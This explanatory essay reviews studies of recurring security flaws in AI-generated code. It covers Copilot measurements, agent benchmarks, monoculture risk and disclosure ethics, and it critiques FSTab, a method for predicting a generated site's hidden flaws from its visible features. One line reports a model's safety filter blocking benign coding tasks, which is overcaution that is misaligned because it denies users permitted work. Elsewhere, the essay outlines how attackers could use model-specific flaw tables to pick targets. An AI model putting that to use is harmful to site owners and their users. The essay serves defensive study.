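# Studying vulnerabilities in AI-generated code without helping attackers

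## Why the same research helps defenders and attackers

A code model is an AI model that writes computer code from instructions in ordinary language. Some do only this, and others are general chat models that also write programs. Many now work as agents, which read a project's files, write new ones and run the result. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) explains that code models learn mostly from public, human-written code. Much of that code comes from sites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. It contains mistakes, and models reproduce some of them.

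A model-level weakness is a flaw that a model tends to reproduce across many programs. Researchers look for these weaknesses by probing, which means querying a model systematically and analysing its output for recurring flaws. Their findings help both those who want to repair the affected programs and those who want to break into them. Knowledge or tools that serve both defence and attack are called dual-use.

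### Code that works and is still insecure

If someone asks a code model for a sign-up page, the model has to choose how the site will store passwords. A well-designed site stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that the site can recompute at login but that nobody can reverse. If the model picks MD5, an old hash function built for speed, the page will still pass tests that check whether visitors can register and log in and whether wrong passwords fail. The weakness matters only if someone steals the database. MD5 is so fast that the thief can hash huge numbers of guessed passwords and look for matches, whereas a function made for passwords, such as bcrypt, is designed to make each guess slow.

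In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave this task to GitHub Copilot, then a new tool that suggested code while a programmer typed. In the plainest version of the task, 18 of 20 valid programs protected the password badly. When the file already loaded bcrypt, 5 of 21 did, including Copilot's top-ranked suggestion.

The sign-up page was one of 89 scenarios in the first large measurement of its kind. Each scenario was an unfinished program that an obvious but careless completion would leave with one known type of weakness. The types came from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to security holes. The researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 completions per scenario and discarded those that did not compile. They checked most of the rest with static analysis, which automatically inspects source code for insecure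 patterns without running it, and judged the others by eye.

| Experiment | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common software weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 477 (44%) |
| Variations on one database task, in Python | 17 | 407 | 152 (37%) |
| Hardware designs, in the language Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28%) |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 (41%) |

The overall figure, about 40%, applies to situations the researchers chose because they invite a flaw. People often misquote it as the share of all AI-written code that is insecure, but ordinary programming contains plenty of code where none of these mistakes can occur. In other respects the researchers counted conservatively. They looked only for the one weakness that each scenario targeted, and they marked doubtful or half-finished completions as safe. They also did not test whether the programs worked, so some of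 the "safe" ones may have been useless.

The database experiment matters more for dual use than the headline number. In the basic version of the task, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. None of 18 were vulnerable when the researchers placed a correctly written database function in the same file, but 17 of 18 were when that function was badly written. Copilot was producing the most likely continuation of the existing code, good or bad. Its flaws were therefore partly predictable from the surrounding code, which is as useful to an intruder as to a reviewer.

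Today's agents are far more capable than Copilot was in 2021, but they still produce working code much more often than secure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six current agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, without mentioning security. It then ran hidden functional tests and real attacks against the finished programs. Depending on the agent, the code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent produced code that both worked and withstood the attacks on 25.1% of them. These tasks, too, all had room for a flaw, and the selection favoured difficult cases. Several of the researchers work on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. A Qwen model was among the six and helped write the tests, though it ranked in the middle.

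Neither result shows a trend, because the tasks differ. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 32 models from seven families on the same 119 tasks, 100 times each, producing 380,800 programs. Newer models wrote more secure code, but no family eliminated the gap between code that works and code that is also secure. For the newest flagship models, between 13% and 28% of programs worked but failed the security test.

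### Monoculture

The damage a repeated flaw does depends on how many systems share it. Security researchers argued about this long before code models existed. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) held that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. The term "monoculture" describes many systems sharing the same components or habits, so that one flaw affects many of them at once. Two years later, Geer wrote in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* that credit for the word probably belonged to the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, who had presented on the subject at a workshop in 1997.

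Geer also made a rough estimate of the risk of monoculture. If a company has *y* computers and each has a chance *x* of catching an infection from outside, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. With 5,000 computers, this reaches one half when *x* is only about 1 in 7,200. A varied network might contain that first infection, but Geer assumed it would spread through the whole company, which would then have an even chance of losing every computer. He saw two ways to respond. A company could embrace monoculture, because identical systems allow it to manage risk consistently, or abandon monoculture in order to survive.

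Applications written with a code model share its coding habits. If 100 of 1,000 applications are vulnerable and their flaws fall evenly into 20 kinds, an attacker who develops one exploit (a working attack on a flaw) can use it against 5 applications. If all 100 have the same flaw, that exploit works against all of them. A survey that reported only the rate of vulnerable applications would give 10% in both cases. Real code is presumably somewhere between the two. If 40 applications shared the most common flaw and the other 60 were spread evenly over 19 kinds, the first exploit would work against 40 applications and each further one against about 3, so most attackers would stop after the first.

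The attacker still has to find the 100 vulnerable applications among the 1,000. That search takes less work if features visible from outside indicate which applications are vulnerable. The Feature-Security Table is based on this idea and links an application's visible features to its likely hidden flaws.

Defenders can use the same arithmetic. One correction at the source prevents 5 flaws if the flaws fall into 20 kinds, and 100 if all the applications share one flaw. The source may be the model, the standing instructions that a product gives it, or a software library that the generated code uses. Santos de Moura and colleagues found an example involving a library in a task on signed tokens, small pieces of data that prove who a user is. Pooled over all 32 models, 73% of the working Go programs checked the signature insecurely, against 4% of the working Python programs. The researchers attribute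 the difference to the usual Python library, which requires the programmer to state which signing method to accept before it will read a token. Nearly all the Python programs therefore stated it. The study compared languages and did not test the effect of changing the default, but the explanation fits what the researchers found when they read the programs.

Changing the instructions helps less reliably. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code to every task. For three of the four models they retested, the share of results that both worked and were secure rose by 15 to 21 percentage points. For the fourth, it rose by about one point. Even the best of the four failed on more than half of the tasks.

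When defenders correct a model, they change only the programs it writes from then on. The 100 vulnerable applications already running stay vulnerable until someone repairs each of them, and their owners may not know they need repair. An attacker's exploit works on any that remain unrepaired. Geer's first option, embracing the monoculture, therefore also depends on these repairs, which nobody can make centrally.

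### Two activities that share a name

Research on AI and vulnerabilities can mean studying flaws in the code a model writes or using a model to find flaws in other software. Researchers generally keep the two apart. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 papers, treats code generation and vulnerability detection as separate tasks with separate test sets. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) distinguishes the generator that writes code, the checker that inspects it and the attacker that tries to break it.

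Studying the code a model writes reveals tendencies, such as a certain tool often using a weak hash in sign-up pages, while using a model to search for flaws turns up a particular bug in a particular program, or nothing. Livshits points out that finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, since a large program has too many possible paths for any search to cover.

Public debate about dangerous AI mostly concerns models that can find and exploit bugs, because they can be used fairly directly as weapons. Studying the code a model writes requires much less. Pearce and colleagues worked black-box, without access to the product's internals. They entered their scenarios by hand and did the whole study on one ordinary PC. An attacker could have done the same, which is the strongest reason to doubt that keeping model-level weaknesses secret protects anyone for long.

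Defensive and offensive work overlap when researchers test whether a suspected flaw in generated code is real, because they may have to attack it, as the security tests in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* do. A rule written against attackers can therefore also block a defensive study that needs a small amount of offensive work.

### The ordinary steps of coordinated disclosure

The security profession has a settled procedure for bugs in single programs, called coordinated disclosure. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the organisation responsible for the software, with enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor confirms the problem and then has an agreed period, often about 90 days, to prepare a fix and deliver it to users. Once the fix is out or the period ends, the finder or the vendor publishes the flaw. It usually receives a CVE, an entry with a unique number in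 the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, so that people discussing it can be sure they mean the same flaw.

Publishing a flaw helps protect people because users learn that they need to update and other programmers learn what to avoid. Setting a deadline for publication also gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw quickly, which it would mostly lack if it could keep the finder silent forever. If attackers are already using the flaw, the finder may publish before the deadline.

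All of this assumes one product and one vendor who can fix it. The sign-up page with the weak hash fits this assumption badly, because only its owner can repair the page and only the company behind the model can change what the model writes next. It is also unclear when the private period should end. The natural time would be when the company corrects the model, but the pages already written with the weak hash would still exist.

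### Access, method and results

Anyone who wants to keep research of this kind away from attackers can restrict access to the model, the method or the results.

Restricting access means limiting who may use a model or which requests it will answer. This can hinder people who want a model to write exploits. It does little against probing, because a request for something like a sign-up page looks the same as any other user's. It also doesn't affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 20 of their 32 models on their own computing cluster, where no company could have refused them. Access limits also hinder defenders. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, although the tasks asked only for working software.

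The method consists of the prompts, scripts and analysis used to find recurring patterns in a model's output. Withholding it forces attackers to recreate it, which deters lazy attackers more than skilled ones. It also stops other researchers from checking the results or repeating the analysis on newer models. An earlier study found that the gap between working and secure code was not narrowing in Llama, the only open-weight family it examined. Santos de Moura and colleagues applied the same public tasks and measures to five other open-weight families and found that the gap had narrowed in all five. Developers choosing a model would want to know this, and they could not have learned it if the method had been secret.

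Results vary most in how much they help attackers. A finding that 40% of test programs were vulnerable gives an attacker almost no help in choosing a target. An attacker could immediately use a list of live applications with a particular flaw, or a list of the names involved in package hallucination, which is a model's reference to a software package that does not exist. Pearce and colleagues released their scenarios, their scripts and the generated programs, which seems right because the programs were made for research and had no users to harm. For findings about live systems, a researcher can publish the rates and give the specifics only to those able to act on them. This may delay attackers, though perhaps not for long. Livshits warns that code written today may not withstand the models of a year from now, and an attacker with a better model may be able to find the flaws without the list.

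## Predicting hidden flaws from what an application shows

A visitor to a website can see its front end, such as the login form, search box and upload button, but cannot read its back end, the code that runs on a server and handles them. If a code model tends to write the same faulty back end whenever it builds a search box, then a search box on a site built by that model is evidence that the site has the fault.

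Kordonsky, Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, turned this idea into a method and measured how well it works. All five researchers are at the Technion in Israel, and one is also at the security company Zenity. Their Feature-Security Table (FSTab), built separately for each model, lists the hidden flaws that have tended to accompany each visible feature in that model's programs. Anyone who knows which model wrote an application can look up its visible features and get a short list of flaws to test first, without any source code.

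The researchers released a first version in February 2026 and a revised one for a workshop at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The two versions give different headline figures, and the detailed results show why.

### Building the table

To build a table, the researchers needed many programs written by the same model. They took their tasks from WebGen-Bench, a public collection of website descriptions, each for a complete application. They used ten tasks from each of five domains: online shops, internal company tools, social media, blogs and dashboards. They randomly picked half of the tasks in each domain for building the tables and kept the other half for testing.

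Each model wrote code for every construction task five times, once from the original description and once from each of four rewordings. The rewordings changed only the phrasing and kept all the requirements, including the colours of the page.

The researchers used six models from the second half of 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok Code and Composer. They ran them through Cursor, a programming environment whose maker also develops Composer. The models produced 1,050 programs in total, about 64 gigabytes of source code.

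The researchers then scanned the programs with two static-analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep. Each tool has a library of rules that each describe one insecure pattern, and it reports a finding when code matches a rule. For FSTab, a flaw is a rule that a scanner reports, so the table predicts which rules a scanner would report for code that the table's user cannot see.

To connect findings with visible features, the researchers listed 59 user actions, such as logging in with a password, uploading a file or submitting a payment. A script assigned each finding to one action based on function names in the surrounding code, the web addresses that code responds to and the libraries it calls. Function names counted most, because programmers usually name a function after what it does.

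The next step was to estimate a conditional probability: if a finding belongs to a certain action, how likely is it to be a certain flaw? The obvious estimate is a plain share. If 6 of the 10 findings for an action are the same flaw, the share is 0.6. But if a rare action has only one finding, the flaw behind it gets a share of 1 on the strength of a single case. The researchers therefore smoothed the estimate by adding half an imaginary finding for every possible flaw:

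P(flaw | action) = (*n* + 0.5) / (*N* + 0.5 × *R*)

Here *n* is the number of findings of that flaw for the action, *N* is the total number of findings for the action, and *R* is the number of different flaws in the data. If *R* is 28, the flaw with 6 findings out of 10 gets 6.5/24, or about 0.27, and the flaw with one finding out of one gets 1.5/15, or 0.1. Smoothing has reversed their order, so the flaw with more evidence now ranks higher.

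Some flaws turn up almost everywhere, so ranking by frequency alone would put them at the top of every list. In the February version, the researchers corrected for this by dividing the probability above by the flaw's share of all findings and taking the logarithm. A flaw scores high if it is unusually common with one action. The researchers also lowered a flaw's score for each other action's list it was already on.

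*Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code* (Peng, 2026) applies association-rule mining to generated code. This technique counts which things occur together, and shops use it to learn which products customers buy together.

The researchers dropped every pairing of action and flaw that they had seen fewer than three times. This left 28 of CodeQL's more than 300 rules and 39 of Semgrep's more than 5,000. FSTab can therefore predict only a small set of common flaws. The threshold is also fairly lenient because the formula counts findings, not programs, so three findings could in principle come from one badly written program.

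To use the finished table, someone notes which of the 59 actions an unfamiliar application offers, looks up each one in the edition for the right model, and merges the lists of rules. In the tests, this gave an average of 4.86 CodeQL rules or 8.03 Semgrep rules per program.

### Scoring a prediction

The researchers compared each predicted list with the flaws the scanner reported in the program's back end. A prediction counts as a success if at least one flaw is on both lists. Coverage is the share of reported flaws that the table predicted. Precision is the share of predicted flaws that the scanner reported.

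In an invented project, the table predicts five flaws and the scanner finds four, with three on both lists. Success is 1, coverage is 3/4 = 0.75 and precision is 3/5 = 0.6. If only one flaw had been on both lists, success would still be 1, but coverage would be 0.25 and precision 0.2.

Success matters to attackers because they need only one way in, while someone trying to repair the whole application cares more about coverage. Low precision wastes time for both, because they test for flaws that are not there. Adding guesses to a list can raise success and coverage but never lower them, so two methods can be compared fairly only if their lists are equally long. The February version misread a success rate of 100% in one domain as meaning that the table had flagged every exploitable feature, but it meant only that there was at least one match per program.

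### Results on unseen programs

For the main test, the researchers pooled the held-out programs of all six models and compared FSTab with random guesses of the same number.

| Scanner | Success with FSTab | 95% confidence interval | Success with random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 69.4% | 59.7% to 77.6% | 10.1% |
| Semgrep | 72.5% | 63.9% to 79.7% | 20.3% |

The table did about seven times as well as random guessing under CodeQL and three to four times as well under Semgrep. An appendix gives slightly different figures for random guessing, 9.4% and 20.8%, but the difference is too small to matter.

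A reader can also work out from the confidence intervals how many programs the percentages are based on, because the standard formula for the intervals depends only on the number of successes and the number of trials. The figures fit 68 successes in 98 programs under CodeQL and 87 in 120 under Semgrep, but the design provides 150 held-out programs, 25 for each model. The missing ones are probably programs in which the scanner found nothing, since coverage is undefined when there is nothing to cover. If so, the table scored a match in about 45% of all held-out programs under CodeQL and 58% under Semgrep. These percentages are closer to the chance of success for an attacker who picks a generated application without knowing whether it is vulnerable. Random guessing would need the same correction, so the table would still do better than chance.

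Beating chance is a weak test, however, because someone with some experience but no table would also do so by guessing the most common web application flaws. A better test of whether FSTab captures a particular model's tendencies is to use a different model's table, which still contains many common web flaws. When Kordonsky and colleagues did this, coverage fell by 16.4 percentage points.

That loss is substantial. Coverage can never exceed success, because a program without a match scores zero on both. Coverage with the right tables was therefore at most about 70%, and using the wrong table reduced it by more than a fifth. But in the detailed results coverage is usually close to success, which suggests that the wrong table still achieved most of the right table's coverage. FSTab seems to record both flaws that many models share and flaws peculiar to one model, with the shared flaws contributing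 more to its predictions.

The abstracts report much higher numbers than the pooled ones. The February abstract of *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* reported up to 94% success and 93% coverage, and the current one reports up to 85.67% average success and 84.97% average coverage. All four figures come from a test that sounds harder, in which the researchers left the target domain out when they built the table. All four are also for the same model, under Semgrep, so they don't show how well FSTab works for a typical model. The February figures are for that model's best domain, and the current ones are its averages over the five domains.

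Another reason to give the cross-domain figures less weight is that the February results don't match the described test size. The headline figure of 94% is 93.75% in the detailed results, or 15 out of 16. According to the February description, the researchers held out only five programs per model in each domain, and no number of successes out of five gives 93.75%. The test must have covered more programs than described, or different ones.

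The researchers also tried their tables on E2EDev, another public collection of programming tasks. Its applications are smaller and offered only 2.5 recognisable actions each, against 8.6 in WebGen-Bench, so there was less to look up and performance dropped. An attacker can therefore learn less from a simple site with little more than a login form. Some combinations of model and domain scored 0% and others 100%, because each percentage was based on only a handful of programs.

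### How persistent one model's habits are

Besides testing the attack, the researchers measured how often a model repeats a flaw. They treated two flaws as the same only if both the scanner rule and the user action matched, so a weak check on a login form and the same weak check on an upload form counted as different flaws.

One measure was how often a model repeated a flaw when a task was reworded. For each task, the researchers listed every distinct flaw in the five programs a model had written from the five wordings, then calculated the share that occurred in more than one program. The six models' averages ranged from 12% to 36%, so even in the most repetitive model, about two thirds of the distinct flaws appeared under only one wording.

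FSTab depends on repetition, but it can work with numbers this low because it needs only the few flaws that recur often. Suppose five programs have ten distinct flaws between them. One flaw is in all five programs, and each of the other nine is in just one. Recurrence is only 10%, yet anyone who predicts the common flaw is right every time. The measure counts every distinct flaw equally, whereas an attacker would give more weight to those that appear in many programs.

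The February version nevertheless called recurrence under rewording a primary predictor of how exploitable a model's programs are. Its results don't support this. Under CodeQL, the model with the second-highest recurrence had the lowest average success rate. The comparison also covered only six models, which is hardly enough to settle the question.

The rewording test also lacks a baseline. Code models choose partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different programs. The test generated only one program per wording, so a flaw may have disappeared because of the new wording or by chance. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran each task 100 times, so they could distinguish a model's recurring behavior from random variation much better.

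Within a domain, between 28% and 46% of a model's distinct flaws occurred in more than one program. Across domains, between 42% and 59% of the flaws found in one domain also occurred in at least one of the other four. The cross-domain figure was higher for every model. The researchers call this difference a "Universality Gap" and conclude that the flaws are characteristic of the model rather than the kind of application.

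The conclusion may be right, but the gap is poor evidence for it because the cross-domain measure is easier to meet. If a flaw appears in 1% of a model's programs in every domain, and each domain has 25 programs, then a flaw found in one domain has about a 12% chance of appearing there at least twice and about a 63% chance of appearing at least once among the 100 programs from the other domains. The larger pool alone produces a wide gap, and some gap would remain even if a flaw were considerably more common in one domain than in the others. The cross-domain percentages are more informative on their own. Roughly half of the flaws that a model produced in, say, online shops also occurred in a different kind of application, so a table built on one kind has some value for another.

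The researchers also calculated recurrence for each action separately, but these scores are based on the least data, and many are exactly 0% or 100%. A score of 100% can mean that a model made a single kind of mistake with that action and made it twice. It does not mean that the model gets the action wrong every time.

### From a match to a break-in

In these experiments, a prediction counts as a success if it matches a scanner's report. Nobody broke into the 98 or 120 programs. A match could lead to a break-in only if several other conditions held, and the evidence for those conditions varies.

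First, the finding has to be genuine. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's to be real flaws. They don't give the sample size, so the margin of error is unknown. If every successful prediction had matched only one finding, about 57% of all predictions would have hit a real flaw under CodeQL and 54% under Semgrep. Many programs probably had more than one match, which would make the true figures higher.

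Scanner errors can make FSTab's predictions look more accurate than they are. If a scanner always flags a certain harmless construction and a model always uses it, the false alarm recurs in program after program, and FSTab's prediction of it counts as correct. The researchers argue that scanner errors matter little because their measures compare rates and do not count flaws, which would be true if the errors were random. They also point out that both scanners showed consistent patterns. This is some reassurance, though two scanners can miss the same flaws or flag the same harmless code. Scanners are weakest at finding mistakes that depend on what the application is supposed to allow, such as letting one customer read another's orders, and FSTab cannot predict flaws that its scanners never report.

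The flaw also has to be worth exploiting. The scoring counts a missing limit on login attempts, which helps an attacker only if some passwords are easy to guess, the same as a hole that exposes the whole database. A table that predicted minor flaws well and serious ones badly could therefore score as well as one that did the opposite.

The attacker must be able to recognise the features from outside. In the experiments, a script identified them from the source code, because labelling hundreds of programs by hand would have taken too long. The researchers say they checked by hand that the labels match what a visitor can see, but they give no error rate. Unlike a real attack, the large test was therefore not black-box, though this is a smaller worry than the others because a login form or a shopping cart is easy to recognise.

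Most importantly, the attacker has to know which model wrote the application. The researchers assumed this knowledge and suggest that real attackers could get it through fingerprinting, which means identifying a model by characteristic traces in its output. Most work on fingerprinting studies models that the investigator can query, but the attacker here has only a finished website. People may also have edited the code or used several models on it. But some products host the applications they generate under their own web address, which narrows down the possible models considerably.

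The researchers add that an attacker who cannot identify the model still has an advantage, because most models produce similar flaws when implementing the same features. The test with the wrong tables supports this claim. It also weakens their other claim, that each model has a distinctive profile, because shared flaws make it matter less which model wrote the application. Measuring how far different models share flaws would require a comparison designed for that purpose.

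One appendix describes an attack on a single application, a matchmaking site that one of the six models wrote. The researchers looked up the site's features in the table and tested three of the predicted flaws. They report confirming two, one that lets a visitor stall the server and one that allows unlimited login attempts. The third test, for a more serious flaw in the login, was inconclusive because the database was not running. By their count, the table's predictions included two of the four types of flaw in the site, which makes success 1 and coverage 0.5.

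This shows that a prediction can lead to a real weakness, but three details weaken the evidence. The appendix identifies the faulty lines in the server's code, which an outside attacker could not have read. The stalling was measured in a local test of the faulty pattern, not on the site under attack. An attacker who trusted the scores would have started with the highest-scoring of the five listed predictions, which could not have been right because it was a rule for Python code and the site's server ran on JavaScript.

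FSTab therefore gives an attacker a better order in which to test for flaws. This helps when attempts are slow or risk detection, but less when the attacker has an automated tool that can test a site for every common flaw anyway.

### What the researchers withheld and what they printed

The revised version's ethics statement describes three safeguards: the researchers studied only benchmark programs, reported their results in aggregate, and dealt only with known classes of flaw. They also left out working exploits and the details of how to turn a scanner rule into an attack.

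Using benchmark programs is the strongest of these protections. The 1,050 applications, like the test programs of Pearce and colleagues, had no users to harm. The study therefore created no list of live targets that could leak, and the researchers had no site owners to warn.

Restricting the work to known classes of flaw protects less. The paper then teaches no new attack technique, but ready-made tools and instructions already exist for known flaws, so an attacker who learns that a site probably has one needs no further help. Leaving out exploits also protects less, because they are the part of an attack that is easiest to find elsewhere.

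The description of the results as aggregate is accurate for the pooled success rates but not for the appendices, which print each model's lookup table with the flaws that accompany each action. The second stage of the attack requires these tables. The appendix on the matchmaking site gives an example of their use, and the paper links to its code.

How much this helps attackers depends on how hard the tables are to rebuild, and rebuilding them takes little money or equipment. The study cost $419.40: $200 for a month's subscription to Cursor and $219.40 for extra use. The researchers ran it on one workstation with an Apple M2 Max processor. They attribute $222.00 of the total to Claude 4.5 Opus, the most expensive model, and $8.10 to Grok Code, the cheapest. An attacker interested in one model would need to spend only part of the total. Success and coverage stopped improving at around 20 construction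 projects. If a project means one program, 20 would have cost about $24 with the most expensive model and less than $1 with the cheapest.

Making the tables takes work as well as money, since someone has to write the scripts and run the scanners. Publishing them saved attackers some of that work but gave them nothing they could not have made themselves. A vetting programme would hardly have stopped attackers from making the tables, since they would only have had to ask the models for ordinary shops and blogs. The tables will lose their value for new applications as newer models replace these six, but not for applications already running.

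Publishing the tables does have legitimate uses. Other researchers can check them against their own data, and developers can see which parts of a generated application to suspect. But most readers would have learned what they needed from the method and the pooled results. Kordonsky and colleagues could have sent the tables to the companies first and published them some months later, with little harm to the research.

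The ethics statement does not mention notifying the companies behind the models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the maker of Cursor). The researchers may have notified them without recording it. Failing to notify them would be harder to defend than publishing the tables. A private report would have taken a few emails, and setting a publication date in advance would have kept it from delaying the paper.

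### Uses for defenders

The researchers present FSTab mainly as a defensive tool. Their most practical proposal is to use it to decide what to check first, because they argue that an auditor can examine five to eight likely flaws in an application but not thousands of generic scanner alerts. They also suggest automatic tests tied to particular features, so that every generated application with an upload form, for example, is tested for the flaws that usually accompany one. A tool could rewrite generated code to make it more secure. Model developers could make security part of training or of how a model picks its output, and could try to make the model rely less on rigid templates. Benchmarks could measure how persistently a model repeats a flaw as well as how often it fails.

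One weakness in the argument about auditing is that an application's owner has the code and can run CodeQL or Semgrep on it to get the actual findings, which FSTab only predicts. For the owner, the table adds at most a sense of which findings to take seriously. Even that help is uncertain, because the table predicts a scanner's recurring false alarms as readily as its correct findings. The table is most useful to someone who cannot see the code, and the obvious example is an attacker.

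Some defenders also have to assess an application from outside, as an attacker does. A company about to buy a generated application may not get to see its source. A hosting service may want to warn the customers most at risk, and an insurer may want to estimate how risky a client's website is. A ranked list of likely flaws would help them decide what to ask about. They would also have an advantage over an attacker, because they can ask the owner which model wrote the application.

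Model developers gain more from the first stage of the method than from the lookup. They know which model they are studying and can generate as many programs as they like. A table of recurring flaws shows them what to correct in the model. Owners and product makers can also improve the instructions a model receives. *SecureForge* (Liu, Einstein and colleagues, 2026) does this through prompt optimisation, an automated search for better instructions.

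Reducing a model's reliance on templates is a more doubtful proposal. If a model varied its code more but made just as many mistakes, there would be as many vulnerable applications as before, and their flaws would be harder to predict for both attackers and the people trying to repair them. A model that always uses one template is easier to correct, provided the template is safe, which is the case Geer made for embracing a monoculture. Replacing the faulty template would be better than making the model vary its code more.

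Kordonsky and colleagues propose these repairs without measuring how well they work, but their method could be used to do so. A developer could build a table before correcting a model, then use it to predict the corrected version's flaws. If the old table still predicted them well, the correction would have failed. If it predicted them badly, the developer would still have to build a new table, because the corrected model may have new recurring flaws.

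## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Kordonsky and colleagues' test with the wrong model's table suggested that models share some flaws but not others. Monoculture can therefore take two forms. In a within-model monoculture, one model repeats a flaw across the programs it writes, while other models given the same tasks do not. In a cross-model monoculture, models from different companies all produce the flaw.

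A model's developer can correct a flaw specific to that model through further training or better standing instructions, and customers can avoid it by switching models. Neither helps much when many models share the flaw. Somebody would have to change the material all the models learn from, such as public example code and documentation, or build safeguards into the libraries used by the code they write, as the usual Python library for signed tokens does.

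### How to tell them apart

Two models that each write vulnerable code on 50 of 100 tasks may have failed on the same 50 or on two entirely different sets of 50, so flaw rates alone can't show whether models make the same mistakes. To find out, researchers need to have several models do the same tasks many times. They can then count how often two programs share a flaw, both when the same model wrote them and when different models did, and compare the counts with what chance would produce.

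*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether different models make the same ordinary errors. Engineers sometimes run several versions of a program and take a majority vote, which helps only if the versions fail on different inputs. To find out whether code models could supply such versions, the researchers had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages and discarded programs that failed three basic tests.

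If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, they would share *F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T* failures on average by chance. For example, two programs that each fail 4 of 10 tests would share an average of 1.6 failures. If they share all 4, the excess is 2.4. The researchers divided the excess by its standard deviation, here 0.8, which gives a score of 3. A score of 0 means the two programs share as many failures as expected by chance.

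The average score was 2.04. Pairs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models, so most of the correlation remained when the models differed. With voting, five versions from more than one model achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five versions from a single model.

Both kinds of monoculture seem to exist here, and the cross-model kind is larger. But these failures were wrong answers to contest problems, and security flaws may follow a different pattern. Shared failures may also have causes other than shared training. The chance formula assumes that all tests are equally hard, but even unrelated programs tend to fail the same hard tests. The researchers analysed unusual inputs separately to reduce this problem, but that cannot eliminate it.

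*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which human programmers independently wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than chance predicts. A full test of cross-model monoculture would therefore include programs that people wrote for the same tasks. If people make a certain mistake as often as models do, the cause might be the task or the way everyone learns to program, rather than anything peculiar to AI.

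### Three models and nine scripts

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) compared security flaws directly, on a much smaller scale. They focused on office workers who ask a chatbot for a small tool and use whatever it gives them. They gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical prompts for three Python scripts: one that collects product data from a website, one that sends emails from a template, and one that sorts new files into folders. Each model wrote each script once, for nine scripts in all.

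The researchers then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, review each script and list at most five vulnerabilities. It listed five every time, 45 in total, and merged the duplicates into 17 classes. Nine classes appeared in code from all three models, five in code from two, and only three in code from one. The researchers scored each class with CVSS 3.1, a standard that rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much harm that would cause. The models' weighted totals differed by less than 10%. Kahn and Hastings concluded that the risk depends on the kind of task rather than the model.

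The similar totals are weak evidence that the models make the same mistakes. Every model had three scripts with five findings each, so a model with six flaws per script would have looked much like one with thirty. Nobody checked the findings by hand, and the same AI tool found the flaws and decided which ones were duplicates. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so two of the three products may use closely related models. The counts also contain a small error, because the totals for the three models add up to 39 while the overlaps imply 40.

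The overlap is harder to dismiss, but the study doesn't measure how much to expect by chance. The three models' code contained 13, 14 and 12 of the 17 classes. If each model had drawn its classes at random from those 17, all three would have shared about 7.6 on average, not far below the nine that Kahn and Hastings found. If the models could have produced 40 classes, the average would be only about 1.4. The list of 17 leaves out every flaw that all three models avoided, so the data don't show which comparison is fairer.

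### Larger comparisons

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) is a much larger study from IOActive, which sells security testing and advice and so has a commercial interest in finding that AI-written code needs checking. It tested 27 configurations, each a model used either directly or through a coding product. Each configuration received the same 730 prompts, none of which mentioned security, and 72 automated detectors scored the resulting 19,710 programs as secure, partly secure or vulnerable. The models used directly all scored between 54.1% and 62.8%, although they ranged from small models that run on a company's own machines to GPT-5.4.

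Models can have similar scores without sharing flaws, and Flood reports the rate for each class of flaw only for all configurations combined. Some of these rates are still high enough to show an overlap. The detectors found no limit on repeated requests in 80 of 81 relevant programs (98.8%). These programs came from three prompts, so every configuration must have failed on at least two of them. A middling rate is ambiguous. For example, insecure settings for package registries appeared in half of 54 programs, which came from two prompts. Every configuration may have failed on the same prompt, or about half may have failed on both and the rest on neither.

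Readers have reasons besides the company's business to be cautious about the report. It gives the average score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places. It describes memory safety as 100% secure but also reports buffer overflows, a classic memory flaw, in 61.1% of the programs tested for them. A detector can also flag code for lacking a request limit that another part of the system is supposed to set.

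One of Flood's comparisons suggests an alternative to changing one model or changing what all models learn from. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when used directly and 78.7% through OpenAI's Codex app. This difference is more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models used directly. If the difference is real, a company can remove many flaws by changing the product around a model, without retraining the model.

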